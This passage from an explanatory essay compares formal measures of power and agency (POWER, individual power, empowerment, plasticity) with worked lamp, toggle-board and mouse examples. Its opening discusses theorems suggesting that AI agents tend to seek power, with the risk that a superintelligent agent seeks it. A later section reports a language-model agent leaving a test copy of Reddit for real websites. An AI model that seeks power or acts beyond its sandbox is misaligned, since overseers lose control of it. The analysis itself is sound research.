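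*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, raises the opposite worry, that the claim is too easy to prove. If power just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is tautological that power is useful. An early post on the power-seeking results, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, describes one of its own claims as "a bit tautological" because both sides of an equation depend on the same variable. The later theorems are not tautologies, because in the detour example the optimal agent usually passes up POWER. Tarsney replies that even the elementary results have consequences, since an agent that strictly prefers a larger set of lotteries will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival and free information also enlarge the set, or at least never shrink it, if a surviving agent can always do nothing and an informed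 one can ignore what it learned.

The results are most predictive when one option gives nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For every agent that maximises expected utility, such a position is at least nearly as good as any alternative, so the gaps in the ranking hardly matter. Tarsney concludes that the argument is stronger if AI systems get a good chance at such power than if they exist among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having. Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is reason enough to worry, but leaves open whether real goals are anything like random.

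### Do more options amount to power?

Counting options can give a high score to an agent that has no power in the ordinary sense. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything outside, so the theorems imply that most permutations favour entering it. With uniform rewards, an agent that can settle in any of 99 Dreamland states has a POWER of 0.99, while a free agent with ten real outcomes to choose from has 0.91.

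Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily make them harmless. If agents would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and treat it like being switched off, then the number of states poorly predicts what agents do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

The second answer is more plausible, and a different reward distribution can accommodate it. If all 99 states always have the same reward, the POWER of Dreamland falls to one half. But most of the permutations used in the comparison give similar states different rewards again. To exclude those permutations, the modeller must say which differences between states an agent might care about. Empowerment has the same difficulty with the heating dial, whose million settings nobody in the room can tell apart.

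Even when the options are real, an agent can want POWER for any purpose. Thorstad points out that the theorems fit an agent seeking the best position to save the whales as well as one seeking to rule the world. The theorems also concern a single agent in an MDP, where other people can appear only as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

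Whether one agent's power reduces another's depends on what the others want and how they respond. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. If they want different toppings and refuse to defer, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Such conflict gives an agent a reason to disempower others, but Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that there is also a reason not to. Disempowering humanity might remove some of the agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

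## Power as the chance of reaching one's goals, compared with empowerment

Dreamland and the heating dial get high scores because they offer many options that nobody has a reason to want. One way to avoid this is to list the goals a person might have and estimate how likely the person would be to attain each one if they tried. Heitzig and Potham (2026) use this idea to define a measure called *individual power* in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They designed it as part of an objective for AI systems, so it describes a human who shares a world with a robot.

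### The chance of attaining one goal

A goal is a set $g$ of states in which the person has what they want. For the goal "the lamp is lit", the set contains every state in which the lamp is on. The person's *capability* for $g$ in state $s$ is

$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s\notin g \text{ and the process ends at } s,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb E\left[C(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

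The expectation is over the next state $s'$, given how this person acts when pursuing $g$, how other people act and what the robot does. Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ for each step needed to reach it.

Suppose someone who wants light has two attempts to switch on a lamp, each with a 90% chance of success, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Before the last attempt, their capability is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. Before the first, it is $0.9\times(0.9+0.1\times0.81)\approx0.88$. Without discounting, it would be 0.99.

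The main version of POWER assumes optimal play, but capability depends on a model of how the person actually behaves. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe one such model in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. With some probability, the person follows habit. Otherwise, they choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is how well they expect the action to serve their goal. These choices are random at $\beta=0$, and as $\beta$ grows, the person more reliably picks the action they expect to serve their goal best. That action may still be a bad one, because their expectations can be wrong.

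In this model, the person expects the robot to do the worst thing it has not ruled out, but the person's capability depends on what the robot will actually do. Heitzig and Potham chose this pessimistic assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments, which help people plan, and not because it is realistic. The resulting score therefore partly reflects how the designers want the robot to behave, as well as the person's position.

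Heitzig and Potham do not have the robot infer which goal the person really has, because people's goals change, the same behaviour can fit many goals, and any prediction would be uncertain.

### Adding up the goals

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in a chosen family:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, just as an agent that can bring about $k$ observations for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, which work in four stages:

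- Power depends only on the capabilities, whichever goals they belong to, and rises continuously with each of them. Goals for which two states offer equal capability do not affect which state ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Power must then be an increasing function of a sum with one term, $f(C)$, for each goal.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. For example, chances of 0.6 and 0.4 count for more than two chances of 0.5. This makes $f$ convex, which means that each further gain in a goal's capability adds more than the last.
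- Multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a common delay would, never reverses a ranking. The only functions left are multiples of $C^\zeta$ with $\zeta>1$.
- If two situations don't affect each other and each goal is a pair, with one part from each situation, the powers add. The capability for a pair is the product of two capabilities, so the sum for the combined situation is the product of the two separate sums. The logarithm turns this product into an addition.

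The axioms for capability are less restrictive and allow many formulas, from which Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest. They also require every state to belong to at least one goal. The person then always has a capability of 1 for some goal, so their power is never negative.

The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all. With $\zeta=2$, the first person's sum is 2 and the second's is $4\times\tfrac14=1$, so the first has 1 bit of power and the second has 0 bits. With $\zeta=1$, both would have 1 bit.

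The table shows the measure for the stairwell lamp, where the two goals are light tonight and darkness tonight. The starting state belongs to neither goal. This relaxes the rule that every state must belong to a goal, and it allows negative scores.

| Situation | Chance of light if wanted | Chance of darkness if wanted | Power, $\zeta=2$ | Power, $\zeta=1$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
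| Switch always works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch works 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Switch works 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.47 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Lamp is always lit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta=2$, partly because it puts the coin toss, which they interpret as nature having all the power, as far below zero as full control is above it. But with this exponent, someone whose switch works 60% of the time has less power than someone who can only watch a lamp that never goes out, although only the first person has any influence. The watcher has more power because the measure rewards reliability, and the watcher is certain to attain one goal. This happens for any $\zeta$ above about 1.36.

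With $\zeta=1$, individual power in the table is never below empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that this holds for any one-step choice in which each outcome is a separate goal and the person is fully rational. If the person makes mistakes, individual power can be lower than empowerment. For example, if the switch always works but the person chooses the wrong position one time in ten, empowerment is still 1 bit, while individual power falls to 0.85.

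Mistakes also limit how many options are worth having. Suppose each item on a menu satisfies a different goal, and the person chooses by the rule above with $\beta=3$, where the right item has $Q=1$ and the others have $Q=0$. They pick the right item 83% of the time with five items, 53% with 19, and only 17% with 100. At $\zeta=2$, their power is 1.80 bits with five items, 2.40 with 19, and 1.51 with 100, whereas empowerment rises from 2.32 bits with five items to 6.64 with 100. The menu size that maximises power is about $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$, which is 19 here. Even at that size, the person gets the wrong item almost half the time, so maximising this measure does not ensure that people reliably succeed.

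### What an observer can learn about the goal

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power to empowerment through a third quantity. Imagine an observer who watches a person for $T$ steps and initially considers $N$ goals equally likely. Let $G$ be the person's goal and $\xi$ the history of states. *Goal revelation* is the information that the history gives about the goal:

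$$\mathrm{Rev}(s)=I(G;\xi\mid s)=\log_2 N-H(G\mid \xi,s).$$

Revelation is zero if the person acts the same way whatever they want, and $\log_2 N$ if the history always identifies the goal. It can be lower than $\log_2 N$ because several goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours produce the same history. For example, if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the history reveals at most 1 bit about the goal.

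The main theorem places revelation in a chain:

$$B(s)\;\le\;\mathrm{Rev}(s)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal E(s).$$

Here $I(A\to\xi\mid s)$ is the directed information from the person's actions to the states, $\mathcal E(s)$ is empowerment, and $B(s)$ is a minimum computed from individual power.

Directed information cannot exceed empowerment because empowerment is its maximum over every way of acting, and the person's actual behaviour, averaged over their possible goals, is one of those ways.

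Revelation cannot exceed directed information because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. This would follow from a standard rule about information passing through a chain of variables, except that the person also reacts to earlier states, and the rule doesn't allow for such feedback. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a result that Massey proved for channels with feedback, which also gives the exact difference:

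$$I(A\to\xi\mid s)=\mathrm{Rev}(s)+I(A\to\xi\mid G,s).$$

The last term is influence that the goal does not explain, such as the effects of random exploration. It is zero if the person follows a deterministic policy for each goal.

The minimum $B$ comes from a simple way of guessing. Assume that no history satisfies two goals at once. The observer names whichever goal the person attained, and is right at least as often as the person's average capability. Since $C^\zeta\le C$, that average is at least $2^{I(s)}/N$, so the observer's error rate is at most $e=1-2^{I(s)}/N$. *Fano's inequality* then limits the uncertainty that remains. The observer may be unsure whether the guess is wrong and, if it is, which of the other $N-1$ goals is right. Therefore

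$$B(s)=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. If $e$ is higher than the error rate of random guessing, $B$ is zero.

$B$ rises with individual power and reaches $\log_2 N$ when the agent can reach every goal with certainty. Individual power is not part of the chain, and it can exceed empowerment, as the lamp table shows. For the switch that works 90% of the time, with $\zeta=1$, all four quantities in the chain equal 0.53 bits. With $\zeta=2$, $B$ falls to 0.30 bits and the other three stay the same.

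### The toggle board

High empowerment does not imply that the person can attain any goal. In a counterexample from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it and a board with seven toggles. The person wants to enter one of the rooms and has three steps to do so. A robot can either open the rooms and freeze the toggles, or activate the toggles and lock the rooms.

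| Robot's choice | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate the toggles | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Open the rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the board active, the person can flip one of seven toggles or none at each of three steps, which gives $8^3=512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, they can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hub, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock every room they might want to enter. Nobody could infer the person's goal from the history either, because repeatedly trying a locked door leaves the same history whichever door it is.

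The gap remains even if we count only final states instead of whole histories. The board offers 64 arrangements, or 6 bits, and the rooms offer five locations, or 2.32 bits. Adding toggles or steps widens the gap without limit.

These numbers conflict with the hope that empowering people will generally help them get what they want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) proved that a person's effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of their average reward. Their theorem assumes a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and goals spread evenly over all the states. The last assumption fails on the toggle board, because the person cares only about which room they enter and not about how the toggles are arranged.

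How often the problem arises in practice depends on how much of an agent's influence is relevant to its tasks. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated the effective empowerment of AI agents from records of their text, measuring how much information an agent's action gives about the state at a random later time. Four language models browsed copies of websites in four domains. In three domains, empowerment rose with average reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, an online shop, there was no such relationship, possibly because the difficult part was reasoning about prices.

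The exceptions resemble the toggle board. On a copy of Reddit, 40% of the runs by the model Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. This gave the model relatively high empowerment, although it did poorly at the tasks. In a retail customer-service test, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. Song and colleagues therefore recommend using empowerment alongside measures of task success. With only four models in one test and three in the other, the correlations are also weak evidence of how well empowerment would predict other models' performance.

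### The scrambled interface

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues quantify the problem of the scrambled television remote, using an interface for two equally likely goals. In the working version, the person gets what they want 90% of the time, and otherwise the interface fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. In the scrambled version, the two successful outcomes are swapped.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Success rate | $B$, with $\zeta=1$ |
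|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Scrambled | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

In both versions, an observer who knows the wiring can identify the goal whenever the interface does not fail and learns nothing when it does, so they learn 0.9 bits on average. The working interface has the same success rate as the 90% switch, but the observer learns more from its history because a failure doesn't look like success at the other goal. $B$ is the same in both cases because it has to hold even when failures are misleading.

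More generally, if all goals are equally likely, rearranging which goal leads to which history never changes revelation, so no formula based on revelation alone can guarantee any chance of success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with the similar, earlier observation that randomly reassigning a user's keys doesn't change the information between key presses and outcomes. Reddy and colleagues responded by rewarding interfaces that people use consistently, assuming that people press keys more erratically when the layout is unintuitive. Measuring individual power detects the scrambling without that assumption, but requires knowing whether the person has learned the new layout.

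### The measures in random worlds

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random states, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was one of the goals. The simulation drew each action's outcome probabilities at random. The person took one step, choosing the action most likely to attain their goal.

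The chain held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and $B$ 0.274, so the person used most of the available influence in pursuing goals, and $B$ accounted for a little over half of what the history revealed. Individual power, with $\zeta=1$, averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice the average empowerment. The history left 1.83 of the initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal unresolved. Only 0.14 bits of this remained because two or more goals required the same action, and the rest because of noise in the outcomes.

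Here, ranking states by $B$ gives the same order as ranking them by individual power. The comparisons use *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of states that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Average Kendall's tau | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Revelation and $B$ | 0.619 | 41.8% |
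| Empowerment and $B$ | 0.581 | not reported |

A tau of 0.751 means empowerment and revelation rank about seven in eight pairs of states in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best state only 2% of the time, so the 57.8% agreement is far above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment.

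Agreement was weaker in larger worlds. Tau between empowerment and revelation was about 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation's design also made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and no interface was scrambled. It therefore shows how the measures differ without these problems, but not how often the problems occur.

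### The price of bringing goals back

Individual power avoids both failures by specifying what people might want and how they would pursue it. Somebody has to supply this information, and the result depends on what they supply.

A person's measured power depends on how goals are divided up. Someone who can choose light or darkness with certainty has 1 bit of individual power. If the list of goals replaces "light" with four levels of brightness, and the person can choose any of them, their power rises to $\log_2 5\approx2.32$ bits without any change to the lamp. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor or manipulated list could distort the measure in this way. Their axioms also treat all goals alike, so being able to recover from an illness counts no more than being able to choose the colour of one's socks, if each is a single goal on the list.

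Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding this choice by making every possible state a goal. But this brings back the problem with the toggle board. Counting only final states, the active board would offer 64 attainable goals and the open rooms five, so individual power would also favour locking the rooms. The measure avoids the problem only if somebody has decided that the toggles don't matter. They also mention weighting the goals by how likely the person is to have them, which would require the robot to estimate people's goals after all.

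The model of the person is harder to check than the list of goals. To calculate someone's capability for becoming a pilot, a robot must predict how they would act if they wanted to be one, and there is no direct evidence of this for a person who has never wanted it. The theorem connecting power to revelation is about the person as modelled, so it applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

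Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial way round this, with a second lower bound on revelation that uses records of what happened. Let $P$ be the share of interactions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and let $q$ be the average share of all the listed goals that an interaction satisfied, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. With $h$ again standing for the entropy of a coin,

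$$\mathrm{Rev}(s)\;\ge\;-h(P)-P\log_2 q-(1-P)\log_2(1-q).$$

This bound also allows goals to overlap. If people succeed 80% of the time and an average interaction satisfies two of ten goals, the history reveals at least 1.2 bits. If people never succeed but two of the other goals always come about, the bound is still 0.32 bits, so a positive bound is evidence of success only when $P$ is greater than $q$. Computing the bound also requires a record of what each person wanted, and anyone with that record already knows the success rate, which measures more directly whether people get what they want.

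Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training the model or choosing the goals could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. In the scrambled remote example, a robot that wrongly assumed the viewer knew the new layout would calculate that they could choose freely among three channels, which is 1.58 bits of power, even though every button they pressed gave them the wrong channel.

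## Influence in both directions between agent and environment

Empowerment, POWER and individual power all concern what an agent can do to its surroundings. Steering also requires the surroundings to influence the agent. Someone who wants the stairwell lit has to set the bottom switch according to the position of the top one, so what they see must affect what they do. Abel and colleagues call the influence of observations on actions *plasticity* and measure it with the same formula as empowerment. The same formula works because swapping the sets of actions and observations turns an agent into an environment, so any quantity defined for one side of the interface can also be defined for the other.

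### Plasticity over any stretch of time

Ordinary directed information compares two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning. It can't tell us how much an agent's observations this morning affected its actions this afternoon. Abel and colleagues therefore define *generalised directed information*, which runs from $X$ during steps $a$ to $b$ to $Y$ during steps $c$ to $d$:

$$I(X_{a:b}\to Y_{c:d})=\sum_{t=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\left(X_{a:\min(b,t)};\,Y_t\mid X_{<a},\,Y_{<t}\right).$$

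Each term is the information that the chosen part of $X$ gives about $Y_t$ beyond what $X_{<a}$ and $Y_{<t}$ already give. Conditioning on $X_{<a}$, the $X$ values before step $a$, removes some false signs of influence. For example, if $X_1$ alone determined both $X_3$ and $Y_4$, those two would be correlated even though neither affected the other. When both windows cover the whole sequence, the formula reduces to ordinary directed information.

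The plasticity of an agent $\lambda$ relative to a set of environments $\mathcal E$ is

$$\mathfrak P(\lambda,\mathcal E)=\max_{e\in\mathcal E} I(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d}).$$

With a single environment there is nothing to maximise over, and the formula gives the agent's actual plasticity in that environment. Empowerment likewise has a realised version, $I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d})$ for one particular agent. If the agent acts first in each round, its action can depend only on observations from earlier rounds, so the observations in each plasticity term stop one round earlier.

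An agent has zero plasticity if it follows a fixed schedule, responds only to its own past actions or always acts with the same probabilities. A deterministic agent can be highly plastic, like the one that copies each coin toss it sees on a screen. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's account of a talk Abel gave in March 2026, describes an experiment with a learning algorithm that chose between two slot machines. As the experimenters made it choose at random more often, its plasticity fell, reaching zero when every choice was random. When they gave it optimistic initial estimates of the machines, its empowerment rose, because it tried both machines instead of settling on one.

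### Dividing the shared information

The information that actions and observations share splits exactly into the two directions of influence. For two rounds in which the agent acts first, the standard rule for adding up mutual information gives

$$I(A_1A_2;\,O_1O_2)=\underbrace{I(A_1;O_1)+I(A_1A_2;O_2\mid O_1)}_{\text{actions to observations}}+\underbrace{I(O_1;A_2\mid A_1)}_{\text{observations to actions}}.$$

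Adding one round at a time extends this to any length. James and Peter Massey proved this *conservation law* for ordinary directed information in 2005, and Abel and colleagues extended it to arbitrary windows, treating everything before the windows as known.

The stairwell lamp shows what each part of the sum measures. Suppose a coin flip sets the top switch every evening and the agent sees the result before acting. Each evening's observation consists of the lamp and the next evening's top switch. The agent always gets the lamp the way it wants, though it may want it on some evenings and off on others.

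| What the agent wants | Realised empowerment per evening | Plasticity per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Light every evening | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Light on a random 80% of evenings | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Light on a random half of evenings | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If the agent always wants light, the top switch determines its action, so its actions give no information about the lamp beyond what the earlier observations gave. If the agent is equally likely to want light or darkness, at random, its switch is up half the time regardless of the top switch's position, so observing the top switch doesn't help predict the action. Mathematically, this agent is the same function as one that sets its switch at random and wants nothing.

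Plasticity therefore measures how well observations predict an agent's actions, and realised empowerment measures how much the remaining variation in those actions affects what comes next. The agent succeeds completely in all three rows, but neither quantity measures success. Potential empowerment, the maximum over all policies, is 1 bit in every row.

### Two names for one quantity

An agent's realised empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. The first equality holds because the agent's empowerment is $I(A\to O)$. If we treat the environment as the agent, it receives $A$ and emits $O$, so its plasticity, the information from what it receives to what it emits, is also $I(A\to O)$.

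The result follows so directly from the definitions that it is nearly a definition itself. Abel and colleagues listed it as a main finding in their preprint, but in the published abstract they say only that the two concepts use the same measure with the direction reversed. The result is still useful because it implies that every agent, however capable, has zero empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to actions.

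The equality is easiest to interpret when the environment is another agent. Suppose Alice and Bob play poker, and each observes the other's actions. Alice's influence over Bob then equals Bob's openness to influence by Alice. Abel and colleagues add that a player with more chips can make more different bets. If Alice can choose among eight bets, one bet can convey up to 3 bits to Bob, compared with 1 bit if she has only two. But if Bob folds every hand whatever she does, her influence over his play is zero. Bob will still steadily lose his chips, so an agent can be closed to another's influence without having power.

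### The limit on the sum

For a single agent, the conservation law also limits plasticity and realised empowerment together. Their sum is the information that the actions and observations share, which cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. Over the same $k$ rounds,

$$\mathfrak E(\lambda,e)+\mathfrak P(\lambda,e)\le k\,\min\left(\log_2|\mathcal A|,\ \log_2|\mathcal O|\right).$$

With two actions and two observations, the limit over ten rounds is 10 bits. An agent that acts at random in an environment that echoes every action has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. An agent that copies coin tosses shown on a screen has no empowerment and 9 bits of plasticity, 1 bit short of the limit because its first action comes before the first toss.

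Abel and colleagues illustrate a gradual trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of $n+1$ rooms, numbered 0 to $n$. Each room has a light and a lever. In room $i$, the lever controls the light with probability $i/n$, and otherwise a coin flip does. The mouse sees only the light in its own room. The table gives per-step values for a simplified five-room version in which the mouse stays in one room and sets the lever to "on" or "off" at each step.

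| Room | Chance that the lever decides | Empowerment if the mouse sets the lever at random | Plasticity if the mouse copies the last light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 25% | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | 75% | 0.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 4 | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In room 0, the light provides a new coin toss at every step, but the mouse can't affect it. In room 4, a mouse that copies the last light repeats its first choice forever. If the coin's bias drifts, a mouse that stays in room 4 can never detect the change, while a mouse in room 0 is in the best place to track it. The last two columns describe different mice. In the middle rooms, each mouse has zero of the quantity in the other column and so falls short of the 1-bit limit.

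The limit restricts an agent less than it may seem to. Hadi reports that Abel stressed that an agent far below the limit can increase its plasticity and empowerment at the same time. The limit also applies only within a single pair of windows, so the mouse can spend the morning learning in room 0 and the afternoon controlling the light in room 4. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who attended the talk, compared this to development in many species, where the young are highly plastic and have little control, and adults are the reverse. The limit covers realised empowerment but not potential empowerment. The agent that lights the stairwell every evening has 1 bit of plasticity and 1 bit of potential empowerment per evening, and this total of 2 bits is twice what the formula would allow if it applied to potential empowerment.

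Csaky proves a version that depends on the capacity of the connection instead of the number of symbols. If everything that links actions to observations passes through a record with at most $b$ bits of entropy, plasticity and realised empowerment add up to at most $b$. For example, if an operator controls a rover over a radio link that carries 100 bits in an hour, the influence of the commands on the readings plus the influence of the readings on the commands can't exceed 100 bits in that hour, however many different commands and readings are possible. Increasing the link's capacity can increase influence in both directions.

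### When the surroundings leave nothing to chance

In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, because its past actions fix all its past observations. Once the past actions are known, the observations don't help predict the agent's next action. For example, a cook may follow a printed recipe, reading one step at a time. The recipe influences everything the cook does, but its text is fixed, so the cook's plasticity is zero.

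Abel and colleagues reply that a deterministic environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to. They suggest creating alternatives through interventions that each change the environment, then measuring plasticity relative to that set of alternatives. Continual learning researchers do something similar when they shuffle the labels on a network's training images or switch an agent between video games.

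If every environment in the set is deterministic, each gives zero plasticity, so the maximum over the set is also zero. Choosing among the environments at random can make plasticity positive. For example, if the cook opens the book at one of eight equally likely recipes, and each recipe calls for different actions, the cook's plasticity is 3 bits.

The other suggestion is to measure how observations influence the agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. An agent that remembers only its last five observations may find a deterministic environment unpredictable, because it has forgotten the earlier observations it would need to predict it. The measured influence can then be positive if the agent's actions are partly random. If the agent is deterministic too, the entire history is fixed in advance, and every measure of this kind is zero.

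Exchanging the agent and the environment gives a result that matters more for measuring power. An agent with a deterministic policy has zero realised empowerment in every environment, because its observations determine its actions. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position therefore has zero realised empowerment, even if it wins every game.

### A test for agency

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is best thought of as an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. In a post about the work, Abel explains that a system that can't adapt only affects its environment, while one that can't steer is only affected by it. The test correctly excludes a rock and a machine that repeats one output whatever it receives.

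But if the test uses realised values, it excludes too much. The deterministic chess program fails because it has no realised empowerment. The resident who wants light on a random half of evenings also fails, for lack of plasticity, despite adjusting to the top switch every time. Moving the top switch would change what this resident does on a given evening, so the switch has a causal influence on the resident without any shared information. Abel warned at the talk that the measure can differ from causation in the interventionist sense.

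Potential empowerment would let the chess program qualify as an agent, but it depends only on the available actions and the environment, so it is the same for every agent that could occupy that position. A timer wired to a lamp has as much potential empowerment as a person at the switch. Plasticity alone would then have to distinguish agents from other systems, but even a thermostat has plasticity.

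The symmetry also makes it hard to tell an agent from its environment. If an agent has positive realised values for both quantities, so does its environment, because swapping the two sides only swaps the values. If a slightly erratic thermostat in a draughty room is an agent, the room is one too. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets three conditions that avoid this problem. An agent must define its own individuality, be the active source of activity in its environment, and regulate that activity according to norms. The second condition is an asymmetry, so a test that gives the same answer when the two sides are swapped cannot detect it. The third requires a notion of success and failure, which neither quantity includes.

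These conditions are harder to measure than two amounts of information. According to Hadi, Abel described plasticity and empowerment as parts of an account of agency that still lacks goals, intentions and internal models. The test works better for detecting missing influence than for defining an agent.

### Maximising plasticity

Researchers have many methods for training agents to maximise empowerment. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, published in September, derived one for plasticity. A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a situation as an immediate gain plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Theirs is

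$$V(s,a)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{\pi(a'\mid s,a,s')}{q(a'\mid s,a)}+\gamma V(s',a')\right].$$

After taking action $a$ in state $s$, the agent sees the next state $s'$ and chooses its next action $a'$. The denominator $q$ is the probability of $a'$ given $s$ and $a$ but not $s'$. On average, the logarithm equals the information that the next state gives about the next action. If three next states are equally likely and the agent responds to each with a different action, this average is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. If the next state is certain, the average is zero.

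Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly applying the equation to any starting guess leads to its unique solution, because each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. They also prove that there is always an optimal deterministic policy. Finding one is laborious because $q$ depends on the responses to all possible next states, so the algorithm has to choose those responses together.

In a world with two states and two actions, where plasticity can be at most 1 bit per step, the method reached about 0.92 bits with zero empowerment, as expected for a deterministic policy. In another test, an agent steered along a five-lane road in a random wind. Plasticity was lowest when the agent tried to steer off the edge, because the wind could at most cancel the turn, so the agent's next lane was certain and it had nothing to respond to.

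A third world had one room where every move led to a random place and another where the agent could move as it chose. The agent went to the random room. Reacting differently to each random event counts as plasticity even when there is nothing to learn from it, so maximising plasticity alone is a poor way to produce an agent that adapts usefully. Lucas and Precup suggest combining plasticity with empowerment and reward. They also acknowledge that their equation doesn't fully match the original definition, since policies with equal value under their equation could differ in total plasticity.

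### Several agents at once

When two agents share an environment, the effect of one agent's action depends on what the other does. If the agent takes action $a$ and the other agent takes action $b$ with probability $\pi(b\mid s)$, then

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The channel from an agent's actions to later states is undefined without the other agent's policy $\pi$, so its capacity can't be computed. A resident who can't see the top switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp if the neighbour leaves that switch alone, and 0 bits if the neighbour tosses a coin or copies the bottom switch. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore fix the robot's policy before computing a person's empowerment. This works when the robot's policy is known, but not when both agents choose actions by computing their own empowerment, because each calculation depends on the result of the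 other.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, from April 2026, resolves the circularity by looking for an equilibrium. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future state, and the other agents' actions as noise. The method first builds a linear approximation of the system, based on what would happen if no agent acted. Each agent then sends random signals of limited strength, spread across its possible actions to maximise its own empowerment given the noise from the others. Since this changes the noise the others face, the agents take turns adjusting until none can gain by changing alone. Under certain conditions, this process always reaches the same equilibrium.

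In the simplest case, with one number to control, agent 1's empowerment is

$$\mathcal E_1=\frac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{f_{11}^2P_1}{\sigma^2+f_{12}^2P_2}\right).$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the strengths of the two agents' signals, $f_{11}$ and $f_{12}$ are their effects on agent 1's state, and $\sigma^2$ is the sensor noise. If $f_{11}$, $f_{12}$ and $\sigma^2$ are all 1 and $P_1$ is 3, agent 1 has 1 bit when agent 2 does nothing, but only 0.40 bits when agent 2 also signals with strength 3.

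The equilibrium makes the number well defined, but it assumes that the other agents send the signals that maximise their own influence, which may not resemble what they actually do. When an agent then picks its real action, the method assumes that all the others do nothing. It also considers only action sequences fixed in advance, so it leaves out any control an agent could gain by reacting to the others.

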